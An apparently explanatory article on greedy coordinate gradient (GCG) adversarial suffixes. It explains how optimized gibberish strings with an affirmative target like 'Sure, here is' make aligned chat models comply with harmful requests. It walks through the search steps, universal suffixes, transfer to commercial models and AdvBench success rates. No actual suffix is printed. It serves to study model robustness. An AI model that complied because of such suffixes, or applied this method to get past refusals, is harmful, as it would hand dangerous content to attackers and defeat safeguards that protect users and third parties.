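# Optimized gibberish suffixes that make language models comply with harmful requests

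## Language models, refusals and adversarial inputs

An adversarial suffix is a short, mostly unreadable string, produced by an automated search, that an attacker adds to the end of a request so that a chatbot answers what it would otherwise refuse. For example, a user asks a chatbot how to build a bomb, and it declines. The user then repeats the request, followed by about twenty fragments of words, punctuation and code that make little sense together. This time the chatbot begins with "Sure, here is" and attempts the instructions. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that a program could reliably produce such strings using a search method they named greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Strings they found on small, freely downloadable models also worked on commercial systems whose internals they could not see,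 including the ChatGPT of that year.

Gibberish suffixes that make language models comply with harmful requests are a security problem, but they also bear on how humanlike the models are. Because language models learn from text that people wrote, some researchers expect them to behave only in ways that a person might. The suffixes seem to be evidence against this, since a person who refuses to explain how to make a bomb is unlikely to agree after hearing twenty syllables of nonsense.

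### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. For Meta's Llama models the list has about 32,000 entries, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later account of the attack by Zou and colleagues for general readers. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each entry on the list comes next. A program writes text by repeatedly running the model, picking one token according to those probabilities and adding it to the sequence.

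The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The example below uses "Sure, here" as the opening of an answer and counts it as three tokens. Its numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | "Sure" | "," | "here" | Whole phrase | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 5.52 | 6.3 |
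| Request plus suffix | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.432 | 0.84 | 1.3 |

The loss here is the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular text. A text with a probability of 1 has a loss of zero, and the loss grows as the probability falls. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 6.3 means that the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens at each step.

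In the first row, the word "Sure" accounts for 4.61 of the total loss of 5.52, and the remaining words add only 0.91 once it is in place. Something similar holds for the answer as a whole. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that a model that begins its response with harmful text goes on producing it without further intervention by the attacker. The search therefore looks for a suffix that minimizes the loss on a few opening words of agreement, called the affirmative target, rather than on a complete harmful answer.

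The search drives down the loss of the target, but the suffix usually ends up with a very high perplexity because almost no text contains those fragments in that order. For example, if a model gives each token of a string a probability of one in ten thousand, the string has a perplexity of 10,000.

### From a pretrained model to a chat model

Developers also minimize cross-entropy when they first train the model. They run it over an enormous body of text, most of it written by people and collected from the internet, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the words that actually come next more probable. The resulting pretrained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for this. Internet text contains few instructions paired with answers, so the model does not reliably follow instructions, and a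 faithful model of internet text reproduces the abuse and prejudice in it.

Developers turn a pretrained language model into a chat model by training it further. In instruction tuning, they train it on tasks phrased as instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and developers adjust the chat model's weights to favor answers the second model scores highly. This stage includes refusal training, in which developers reward the model for declining harmful requests. This makes the model less likely to begin its response to such a request with a word like "Sure."

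It does not necessarily drop to zero. Zou and colleagues describe this kind of training as a repair applied to models that can already produce harmful content. Developers also often keep the chat model close to the pretrained model on purpose. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write that all current cutting-edge language models are reinforcement learners with a penalty for straying far from the predictions of a purely predictive base model. This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. On that description, a chat model is still partly a predictor of human writing, modified by learned preferences.

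A chat application places the user's message inside a template, with the developer's standing instructions in front and fixed markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The chat-template tokens that matter most for the attack are those between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's answer. Users can write anything in the message but cannot change those tokens, so an attacker's string never comes immediately before the answer.

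That gap seems to make the attacker's work harder. Carlini and colleagues tried ARCA, one of the best text attacks then available, changing up to thirty tokens to make a model produce a toxic word or short phrase. With the changed tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model with no chat training. The rate was 61% on a version of LLaMA trained to chat but not to avoid harm, and 8% on Vicuna, a LLaMA derivative trained against harmful output. When they moved the changed tokens in front of the question, further from the answer, the LLaMA rate fell to 2%.

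Carlini and colleagues did not see Vicuna's 8% as the good news for refusal training that it appears to be. Their reasons go back to a decade of work on images.

### Adversarial examples, in images and in text

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that an image classifier labeled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make it output a different label they had chosen. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard or impossible to see. In one set of examples, the classifier labeled several different pictures "ostrich" after barely visible changes.

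The classifiers withstand most disturbances but fail on a few particular ones, which random trials almost never hit and an optimizer finds quickly. When the researchers added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the handwritten digits, the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes found by the optimizer, more than ten times smaller by the same measure, brought its accuracy to 0%.

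Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple reason why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. If the classifier's score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with weights of average size *m*, then changing every pixel by a tiny amount ε, in whichever direction raises the score, raises it by ε × *m* × *n*. Because an image has so many pixels, the total can be large even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same method to work. They also argued that a classifier with excellent test results may not have learned the concept behind the labels. It may be a "Potemkin village" that works on naturally occurring data but fails on inputs that are improbable given the training data.

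Neural networks are still vulnerable to adversarial inputs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines them essentially as they were defined in 2013, as natural-looking inputs that are made by small, well-crafted changes to real ones and cause wrong outputs.

Text looked like a harder target than images. A search over images uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input number changes, to adjust pixel values in small steps. Tokens do not allow such small steps. There is no token one hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the gradient may indicate a useful change that no token matches. Testing every string is also infeasible, since twenty positions with 32,000 choices each allow about 10^90 strings. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, adds that it is unclear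 how to measure the distance between two sentences, which makes "the smallest change" hard to define.

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that readers notice a swapped word, and that the swap can change the sentence's meaning. If an attacker changes "good" to "bad" in a film review and a classifier then labels it negative, the classifier is correct. Researchers who attacked text classifiers therefore spent much of their effort on preserving the meaning, for instance by allowing only synonyms.

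By mid-2023, there were two possible explanations for why attacks on Vicuna rarely succeeded. Either refusal training had made the model robust, or the search methods were too weak to find the inputs that would break it. To distinguish between these, Carlini and colleagues tested one search method, ARCA, on problems they knew had solutions. They used brute force to find prompts that made GPT-2 produce a very unlikely next token, then had ARCA search for any prompt with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems, and only 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Because ARCA missed most of the solutions known to exist, its failure to find an attack on a model does not show that no attack exists.

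They also attacked chat models that accept images, because an attacker can adjust pixel values continuously, unlike text. Every attack succeeded on all four model variants. They conjectured that a better method of searching for adversarial text would have the same effect on text-only models, and Zou and colleagues published such a method the following month.

Zou and colleagues suspect that the habits of earlier research were part of the obstacle. Fooling a text classifier with gibberish proves little, because a garbled review has no correct label. With refusals, however, no text that a user adds should in principle make a bomb-making tutorial an acceptable answer. The attacker can therefore add any text without hiding it, which leaves only the discrete search to solve.

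### Access, success rates and ordinary jailbreaks

How an attacker searches for a suffix depends on what they can see of the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one with little or no knowledge beyond the ability to send queries and read the replies. It calls anything in between gray-box. For suffixes, the main practical difference is whether the attacker has the model's weights, which allow them to compute gradients, or only its replies. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Vicuna, while ChatGPT's users see only its replies. A suffix found using an open model's weights can also work on a model that played no part in the search. This is called transfer, and it lets attackers target models whose weights they don't have.

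The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the attack draws an answer that counts as compliant. Papers judge compliance differently. Carlini and colleagues checked for listed toxic words, so they counted it as a success when Vicuna swore and then explained that it was joking. Zou and colleagues asked whether the model had made a reasonable attempt at the task, which sometimes required human judgment. For one Google model, PaLM-2, they sampled eight answers to each request and recorded a success if any of them complied, which gives a higher rate than a single try. Models also differ in how often they comply without an attack. In the same tests, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 complied with 8% of the harmful requests without one, and the two Claude models complied with none. Rates from different papers are therefore seldom directly comparable, even for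 the same model.

Optimized suffixes are one kind of jailbreak, an input that gets around a model's restrictions. The more familiar kind is written by hand. NIST's list of manual techniques includes asking the model to play an unscrupulous character, forbidding it to use the language of refusal, and putting the request into a cipher. Carlini and colleagues recount that early ChatGPT users claimed to be safety researchers who needed examples of what a model should not say, and compare such tricks to social engineering, which is the manipulation of people into doing things. The comparison fits, since a story or a plea might well work on a person too. An optimized suffix instead comes from a search that keeps whatever tokens lower the loss of the affirmative target, whether or not they mean anything to a reader, although some suffixes do contain readable scraps.

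### The human-imitator claim

According to the human-imitator claim, a model trained to imitate human text will behave only as some human writer would. It should therefore never, or at most very rarely, behave in a way that no human writer would in the same situation.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) briefly states the expectation that an imitator will "mostly only act in the way the mentor would". Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a related formal result for one kind of learner that can query its demonstrator. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control throughout, there is an upper limit on its likelihood under the imitator. Ideas like these bear on whether an advanced imitator of humans could threaten humanity with extinction. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably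 Existentially Safe*, consider six arguments that it could and explain why they think each one fails.

The claim covers any situation the model may be in, so a clear case of a response that no human writer shows would count against it. The harmful answer alone has human precedent, since people have written bomb-making instructions and some of what they wrote is in the training data. People also refuse to write them. But there seems to be no human precedent for refusing a request and then complying when gibberish is added to it. A person would more likely ignore the stray characters or ask what they meant. GPT-4 sometimes asked for clarification in 2023. It did so more often when Zou and colleagues joined three suffixes into one long string, and the attack succeeded less often than with a single suffix.

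## How greedy coordinate gradient finds a suffix

GCG begins with meaningless filler, such as a row of exclamation marks, and replaces one token at a time until the model complies. To know whether a replacement helps, the program needs a score. Zou and colleagues used the loss of the affirmative target:

loss = −log *p*(target | prompt)

The prompt consists of everything before the model's answer, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the suffix and the chat-template tokens. The program can change only the suffix. It includes the template tokens every time it computes the loss, so it selects suffixes that work despite the tokens between them and the answer.

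The program computes this loss by placing the target after the prompt and running the model once. This gives the probabilities of all the target tokens, so the program doesn't have to generate an answer.

In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, the paper that introduced ARCA, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) explain how low the loss has to go to guarantee the target when a chatbot always picks the most probable next token. If the target as a whole has a probability of at least one half, which corresponds to a loss of at most 0.69, then so does each of its tokens, and the chatbot is certain to write it. In practice the target often appears at much lower probabilities. In the invented example above, the request with its suffix gave "Sure, here" a probability of only 0.432, but the chatbot would still write the phrase because each of its three tokens had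 a probability above one half.

### Why the target is the opening of an answer

Zou and colleagues give two reasons for not searching for a suffix that makes a complete harmful answer probable, though that might seem more direct. First, there are many ways to explain how to build a bomb, and the version an attacker writes may be much less probable than one in the model's usual wording. Second, a complete answer fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that works on many.

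If the attacker fixes a short opening for the answer in advance, the program can compute gradients from a single run of the model. The attacker could instead let the model write freely and score the result, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation. The program would have to generate the answer one token at a time and then compute gradients back through every one of those runs.

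The target could also be shorter. When Carlini and colleagues attacked models through images, targeting only the first token was often sufficient. With text, however, a suffix can make "Sure" more probable by canceling the request. Zou and colleagues give the example "Nevermind, tell me a joke," to which a chatbot might well reply "Sure" and then tell a joke. They therefore made the target repeat the request, as in "Sure, here is how to build a bomb." A suffix that changes the subject makes this sentence less probable, so the search tends to reject it.

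People who wrote jailbreaks by hand already used a version of this idea when they told the chatbot to start its answer with "Sure, here's." Zou and colleagues tried that too, and it raised GPT-4's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 8% to 13%, and GPT-3.5's from 2% to 6%. A model can refuse that instruction just as it can refuse the request itself. GCG searches for any tokens that make the opening a probable continuation, so it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

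The loss is only a proxy for what the attacker wants. A model might write the target sentence and then decline, which would give a low loss, or comply in other words, which might give a high one. The method works because a model that has begun to comply usually continues, but researchers have to read the answers to tell whether an attack succeeded.

### One step of the search

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is named after greedy coordinate descent, a general technique for minimizing a function of many variables. At each step, the technique tries changing each variable on its own and keeps the change that helps most. In GCG, the variables are the positions in the suffix. With twenty positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, testing every possible single-token change would take about 640,000 runs of the model for each replacement, so GCG uses the gradient to choose which changes to test.

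Tokens can't change by the small amounts a gradient requires, but some quantities inside the model can. A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it looks up in a table with one row per token. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on a related kind of prompt search, explains that this lookup is equivalent to a multiplication. We can write the token as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 in that token's place. Multiplying this vector by the table gives the token's row, and unlike a lookup, the multiplication has a gradient.

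The program can therefore compute how the loss would respond if the 1 became slightly smaller and one of the zeros slightly larger. No real text corresponds to such a mixture. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, a slide deck by Wang, Zou and colleagues, describes this change as replacing the token in one position with "a little bit of" each possible token.

Suppose the gradient for the current token is *g*(old) and the gradient for a possible replacement is *g*(new). Extending these slopes to a complete swap gives an estimate of its effect:

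predicted change in loss = *g*(new) − *g*(old)

*g*(old) is the same for every replacement at a given position, so ranking the replacements only requires comparing *g*(new). One forward pass through the model and one backward pass (which computes gradients) give these values for every token at every position.

A full step then goes as follows, with the settings that Zou and colleagues used in their main comparison.

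1. The program computes the gradient for all 32,000 tokens at each of the twenty positions.
2. At each position, it lists the 256 tokens with the most negative gradients, which are the ones it predicts will lower the loss most. The twenty lists contain 5,120 possible swaps.
3. It makes 512 copies of the current suffix. In each copy it picks a position at random and replaces the token there with a random one from that position's list.
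4. It runs the model on all 512 copies and computes the exact loss of the target for each.
5. It keeps the copy with the lowest loss, which becomes the suffix for the next step.

An example with invented numbers shows why the program checks the exact loss. Suppose the current suffix gives the target a loss of 4.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.8%. The batch contains three swaps, each at a different position.

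| Swap | Position | Predicted change | Predicted loss | Exact loss | Probability of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.0% |
| B | 11 | −1.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 1.4% |
| C | 17 | −0.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.1% |

Swap A has the largest predicted drop in loss, so a program that relied on the gradient alone would choose it, but it barely lowers the exact loss. Swap B has a predicted drop nearly as large, but it raises the loss. Swap C has the smallest predicted drop of the three but the lowest exact loss, so the program keeps it, and the probability of the target more than doubles.

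These errors are expected because the gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current token, while a swap jumps to a different point, where the slope may be very different. Jones and colleagues note that such estimates get worse with distance. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) describes the gradient as "by no means an accurate estimation" of the loss after a swap. Zou and colleagues themselves call the gradients highly noisy.

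The estimates are still useful as a filter because they only need to put enough good swaps into the lists, not identify the best one. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) also treats them as an approximate ranking of swaps. GCG ignores the order within each list and draws at random, so the token ranked 200th at a position is as likely to enter the batch as the token ranked first.

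As published, the algorithm takes the best copy in the batch even if it is worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise between steps. Accepting a worse copy may sometimes help the search leave a dead end, a suffix that no single swap in the batch would improve. The last suffix therefore isn't necessarily the best one. When Zou and colleagues built suffixes to use on other models, they took the one with the lowest loss from each run.

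### What the search costs

A run of 500 steps with 512 candidates per step takes 256,000 exact evaluations and 500 gradient computations. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, report 513,000 model evaluations for a search over two models. This matches 500 steps with 513 evaluations per step for each model, 512 for the candidates and one for the gradient.

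The exact checks take up nearly all of the computation. The gradient needs only one run forward and one backward to narrow 640,000 possible swaps to 5,120, less than 1% of them. The program then uses 512 more runs to test a tenth of those. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) divided the same total of 256,000 evaluations differently, using batches of 256 and 1,000 steps.

Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers, where a single gradient computation can be enough. They add that finding one string can take hours, even on several graphics processors. But someone who already has a working suffix only needs to paste it after a request.

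The search tests only 256,000 of the roughly 10^90 possible suffixes. Since it still succeeds, either its guidance must be good or many suffixes must work, and probably both are true. Zou and colleagues ran one of their searches twice with different random choices and got two different suffixes.

### Where the method came from

Zou and colleagues write that every element of their attack had existed before in some similar form. The use of one-hot gradients goes back to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked a program that sorted news stories by topic. The program read text one character at a time, and the attack worked by changing characters. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" switched the program's label for a story from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

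HotFlip uses the formula above to estimate the effect of every possible character change from one forward and one backward run. It applies the formula in the opposite direction, to raise the loss of the correct label, and chooses changes based on these estimates. To combine several changes, it uses beam search, which keeps a number of promising partial solutions and extends each of them. On average, it needed to change about 4% of the characters to get a wrong label. People could still read the altered stories, and their median accuracy at sorting them fell by less than two percentage points.

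In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) dropped the requirement that the text still look normal. They searched for short sequences of tokens to put before or after any input. Putting three unrelated words before positive film reviews reduced a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Their program used the gradient to propose tokens for each position, then chose among them by their actual loss on a batch of examples.

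Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used much the same search for a harmless purpose. They wanted to know what language models had learned from pretraining alone, so they searched for words that would help a model fill in a blank correctly. With no additional training, RoBERTa judged the sentiment of film reviews with 91.4% accuracy when the search chose the words around the blank, compared with 85.2% when the researchers wrote a sensible sentence themselves. The best wording the search found for RoBERTa was a string of unrelated words. This was evidence, three years before GCG, that the text a model responds to best may not be text a person would think of writing.

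AutoPrompt picks one position, uses the gradient to list the most promising tokens for it, computes the exact result for each and keeps the best. ARCA, which followed in 2023, also works on one position at a time. It averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens, because the gradient at the current token alone may poorly predict the effect of switching to a distant one.

The only change GCG makes to AutoPrompt is to compare swaps at all positions within the same batch, rather than choosing one position in advance. Zou and colleagues call the change seemingly minor but report that it had a surprisingly large effect, even with the same number of evaluations per step.

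They don't explain the effect in detail, but the example above suggests a reason. If AutoPrompt had chosen position 11 for that step, it could have picked only among tokens for that position, and if none was better than swap B, the step would have been wasted. AutoPrompt couldn't have tried swap C until it chose position 17. By then other tokens would have changed, and the swap might no longer have helped. GCG spreads its 512 tests over all twenty positions, about 26 for each, so it needs a good swap at only one of them.

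Zou and colleagues thought ARCA's averaging would probably improve GCG further, but kept the simpler version. The algorithm itself doesn't refer to harm or refusal, which enter only through the choice of request and target. Researchers have since used GCG for many other purposes. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* used it to search for the prompt that produced an image, replacing the affirmative target with a measure of how well a text matches an image. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes it as a common way to generate optimized prompts.

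### The AdvBench tests

To measure the attack, Zou and colleagues created a benchmark called AdvBench. It has two parts:

- **Harmful strings** are 500 pieces of text that a chat model should not write, such as threats, insults and misinformation. They run from 3 to 44 tokens, with an average of 16. The attack succeeds only if the model outputs the string exactly.
- **Harmful behaviors** are 500 requests that a chat model should refuse, such as a request for help with identity theft. The attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply, in any words.

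The researchers wrote 100 strings and 50 requests by hand. They then generated most of the benchmark by showing a few of these at a time to a version of Vicuna without refusal training and having it write more. This was quick, but it seems to have made the benchmark repetitive. Of the fifteen sample requests printed in the paper, three are about stolen or false identities and several more are about breaking into computers. The 500 requests are therefore probably a less varied test than a set of that size could be. The strings also vary a good deal in severity, from death threats to an assertion that the president is above the law.

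The white-box tests used the first 100 items of each part and two chat models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, each with about seven billion weights. The program ran a separate search for each item, with full access to the model. The researchers compared GCG with AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ. All four methods could change twenty tokens and ran for 500 steps.

| Method | Exact strings, Vicuna | Exact strings, Llama-2 | Single behaviors, Vicuna | Single behaviors, Llama-2 |
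|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |

GBDA and PEZ did badly even though the researchers gave each sixteen attempts per item and kept the best. Both methods get around the discreteness of tokens by adjusting continuous values. GBDA adjusts probabilities for the tokens at each position, and PEZ adjusts embeddings. Both then have to convert the result back into real tokens, which is the hard part. Zou and colleagues mention that attacks are relatively easy when the program can use any embeddings, including ones that match no token. But such a solution usually can't be turned into text, and public chatbots accept only text. In their slides, Wang and colleagues therefore advise against working in this continuous space and recommend testing many real token replacements instead.

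The most surprising results in the table are for single behaviors on Vicuna, where AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG. Jain and colleagues found that, without an attack, Vicuna complied with only about 5% of a sample of AdvBench requests. AutoPrompt, a search method from 2020, got it to comply with 95% by adding gibberish optimized toward an affirmative target. For this model, the choice of target seems to have mattered more than the improvement in the search.

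GCG's better search made more difference when the task was harder. When the model had to output an exact string, GCG succeeded more than three times as often as AutoPrompt on Vicuna and nineteen times as often on Llama-2. Its average loss on those strings was also lower, at 0.1 against 0.5 on Vicuna and 0.3 against 0.9 on Llama-2. On Vicuna, GCG's loss fell mostly early in the run, then improved gradually.

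These results also help to explain ARCA's 8% success rate on Vicuna. ARCA had thirty tokens to change and only one to three tokens of toxic text to produce. With twenty tokens to change, GCG made Vicuna produce exact strings averaging 16 tokens 88% of the time. The tests weren't identical, since the attacker in the earlier one could change only those thirty tokens within an ordinary conversation. But the difference is large and points to weak search methods rather than a robust model, as Carlini and colleagues had suspected.

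### What the exact-string test measures

The two parts of AdvBench put the optimized tokens in different places. In the behavior test, the user's message is a harmful request followed by the suffix. In the exact-string test, the user's message is just twenty optimized tokens inside the model's usual template, and the model answers with a sentence that the researchers chose in advance.

The 88% and 57% therefore measure how precisely an attacker can control what a model writes, not how often a suffix overcame a refusal. The prompts contained no readable harmful request, so there may have been nothing to trigger the model's refusal training. This may also explain why GCG did about equally well on both tests with Llama-2. Matching a whole sentence exactly is a stricter standard than getting any compliant answer, but the search for an exact match doesn't have to work against a request the model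 has learned to decline.

In principle, there are enough possible messages for every sentence to have one that makes the model produce it. There are about 10^90 messages of twenty tokens, compared with 10^72 strings of sixteen. That doesn't guarantee that every sentence has such a message. GCG failed on 43% of the strings with Llama-2, though a better search might succeed on some of them.

The exact-string results are in one way harder to reconcile with the human-imitator claim than the jailbreaks are. Someone who first refuses to help with a bomb and then helps is at least doing what they were asked. It is harder to imagine a person reading twenty unrelated fragments and replying with one particular threat, word for word.

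That comparison assumes that the fragments are unrelated to the reply, but the test doesn't ensure this. As published, the algorithm can use any token in the vocabulary, including the words of the target. Some successful messages may therefore contain pieces of the sentence, or even something close to an instruction to repeat it, which people often do when asked. Jones and colleagues partly guarded against this problem when they searched for prompts that led to toxic output, by adding a term to the score that favored non-toxic prompts. The GCG loss has no such term. The success rates alone can't show how many of the messages would look meaningless to a reader.

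### What white-box success is worth to an attacker

Jain and colleagues point out that people who can run this search on a model rarely need to, because they have the model's weights and can train it further until it stops refusing. Many open models also have little refusal training. A suffix that works only on the model used to find it is therefore useful mainly to researchers, who can use it to measure how the model behaves on the worst possible input. It becomes a practical threat if it also transfers to other models.

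## Why one suffix works on many requests and many models

Running a separate search for every request would take an attacker hours of computation each time, and it would only work on models whose weights are public. Two properties of suffixes can remove these limits. Universality is the degree to which one suffix works on many different requests to the same model, and transfer is the degree to which it works on models that weren't used in the search. A suffix can have one property without the other. For example, it might make Vicuna comply with almost any request but have no effect on ChatGPT, or it might work on a dozen models but only for a single request.

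Researchers had already seen both properties in other systems. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed a single, almost invisible pattern that made an image classifier mislabel most of the pictures they added it to. Such patterns also worked well on other networks. In language models, Zou and colleagues note that the triggers Wallace and colleagues found on a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one. Jones and colleagues found a set of three-token prompts on GPT-2, and about half of them also drew toxic text from davinci-002, a later OpenAI model.

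### Searching with many requests and several models

To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues kept the search as it was and changed the score. Each of 25 harmful requests has its own affirmative target. The program tries the same suffix after all of them and adds up the losses:

total loss = loss on request 1 + loss on request 2 + … + loss on request 25

It adds up the gradients in the same way, after limiting the size of each so that no single request dominates. The lists of promising tokens therefore favor swaps that should help on the requests taken together. Suppose swap D changes the loss on three requests by −1.5, +0.4 and +0.6, and swap E changes it by −0.4, −0.5 and −0.3. A search that used only the first request would keep D, but the combined search keeps E because its total change is −1.2, compared with −0.5 for D.

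The program starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the requests so far. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than using all 25 requests from the start. It also needs less computation early on, because checking 512 candidates against 25 requests takes 12,800 runs of the model at every step.

To find a suffix that should transfer to other models, the program also adds up the losses from several models. These models need to share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, because the program can only add their gradients if each entry refers to the same token in every model. The models under attack can use different tokenizers because they receive the finished suffix as ordinary text.

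### How universal the suffixes are

Zou and colleagues made one such suffix for Vicuna-7B and one for Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 25 requests in the search. The suffixes worked on 100% of those requests for Vicuna and 88% for Llama-2. They worked almost as well on 100 new requests, with rates of 98% and 84%.

The Llama-2 suffix succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 56% for suffixes made separately for each request. One possible reason is that a suffix optimized on one request can lower the loss by making one particular sentence more probable, while a suffix optimized on 25 has to weaken refusals in general. But the 84% comes from a single suffix, and another run might have produced a worse one.

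Another reason for caution is that AdvBench is repetitive, so some of the 100 new requests probably resembled the ones used in the search. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, note that 25 of the benchmark's requests contain the word "bomb." (In their title, "universal" refers to transfer across models.) They therefore ran their own searches on 25 requests from a more varied subset and tested the suffixes on five safety benchmarks covering other domains. Most of the suffixes also worked on the new requests when the models had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers.

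Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured how much the similarity between requests matters. For each of four open models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, with different random choices, and tried the resulting 10,000 suffixes on all the other requests. Similarity in meaning was a weak predictor of success. When the similarity between the original request and the new one rose by one standard deviation, the odds of success rose by a factor of 1.04 to 1.9, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. A suffix made for a question about weapons is therefore not much more likely to work on other questions about weapons than on questions about fraud.

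A search on one request can be enough to produce a universal suffix. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2024) generated 50 suffixes on Llama-2, each for a single request, in *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. The best one worked on 92% of their harmful requests. They conclude that GCG suffixes are inherently universal.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the best of 50 may be far from typical. In one experiment, Ball and colleagues made 2,000 suffixes on Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, and tried each on 20 requests. Only 552 of the 40,000 combinations (1.4%) succeeded. Universality varied a good deal between models. On Qwen-2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, far more suffixes worked on far more requests. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

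### What a universal suffix has in common across requests

Huang and colleagues suspect that their best suffixes switch off the model's refusals directly, rather than forcing it to repeat one target sentence. If the same internal mechanism makes the model refuse requests about both bomb-making and identity theft, a suffix that disables that mechanism should work on both.

Ball and colleagues tested a version of this idea using the refusal direction. As a model reads a request, it produces lists of numbers called activations. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction that tends to indicate harm. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it suppresses refusals of harmful ones. For each suffix and request, they computed how far the suffix moved the model away from refusal:

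push = refusal component without the suffix − refusal component with the suffix

The push predicted success on new requests much better than similarity did. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama-3.2 and 35 on Llama-2, with the other two models in between. The suffix also changed the activations in other directions. Those changes mattered less once the analysis included the push, and on two of the models they were associated with slightly less success.

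These are correlations, so Ball and colleagues also changed the search to reward a larger push. With the best of the six settings they tried, successes on Llama-3.2 rose from 552 to 855 of the 40,000 combinations. At the strongest settings, successes fell below 552. This suggests that the push helps cause success, although even the best setting succeeded on only 2.1% of combinations.

Whether a suffix works also depends on how the request is worded. When Ball and colleagues reworded requests, suffixes tended to work better on the versions less aligned with the refusal direction, though the correlations were weak (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2). Zou and colleagues had seen a much larger effect in an informal trial on GPT-3.5. One of them spent up to thirty seconds rewording each request for which the suffixes had failed, and got the model to comply with nearly all of them.

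### Transfer to commercial models

For their transfer tests, Zou and colleagues made three suffixes using the same 25 requests. Two came from separate runs that each used both Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. The third came from a run that added two sizes of Guanaco, another chat model derived from LLaMA. They then tested the suffixes on 388 other requests.

Several open models not used in the search complied almost every time, although ChatGLM-6B complied noticeably less often. One of them, Pythia-12B, was a poor test because telling it to begin with "Sure, here's" worked just as well. The table shows the percentage of requests that five commercial models from 2023 complied with.

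| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 31.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| The one from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 |
| All three joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 14.4 | 38.4 | 1.3 |
| Success with any of these | 86.6 | 46.9 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 2.1 |

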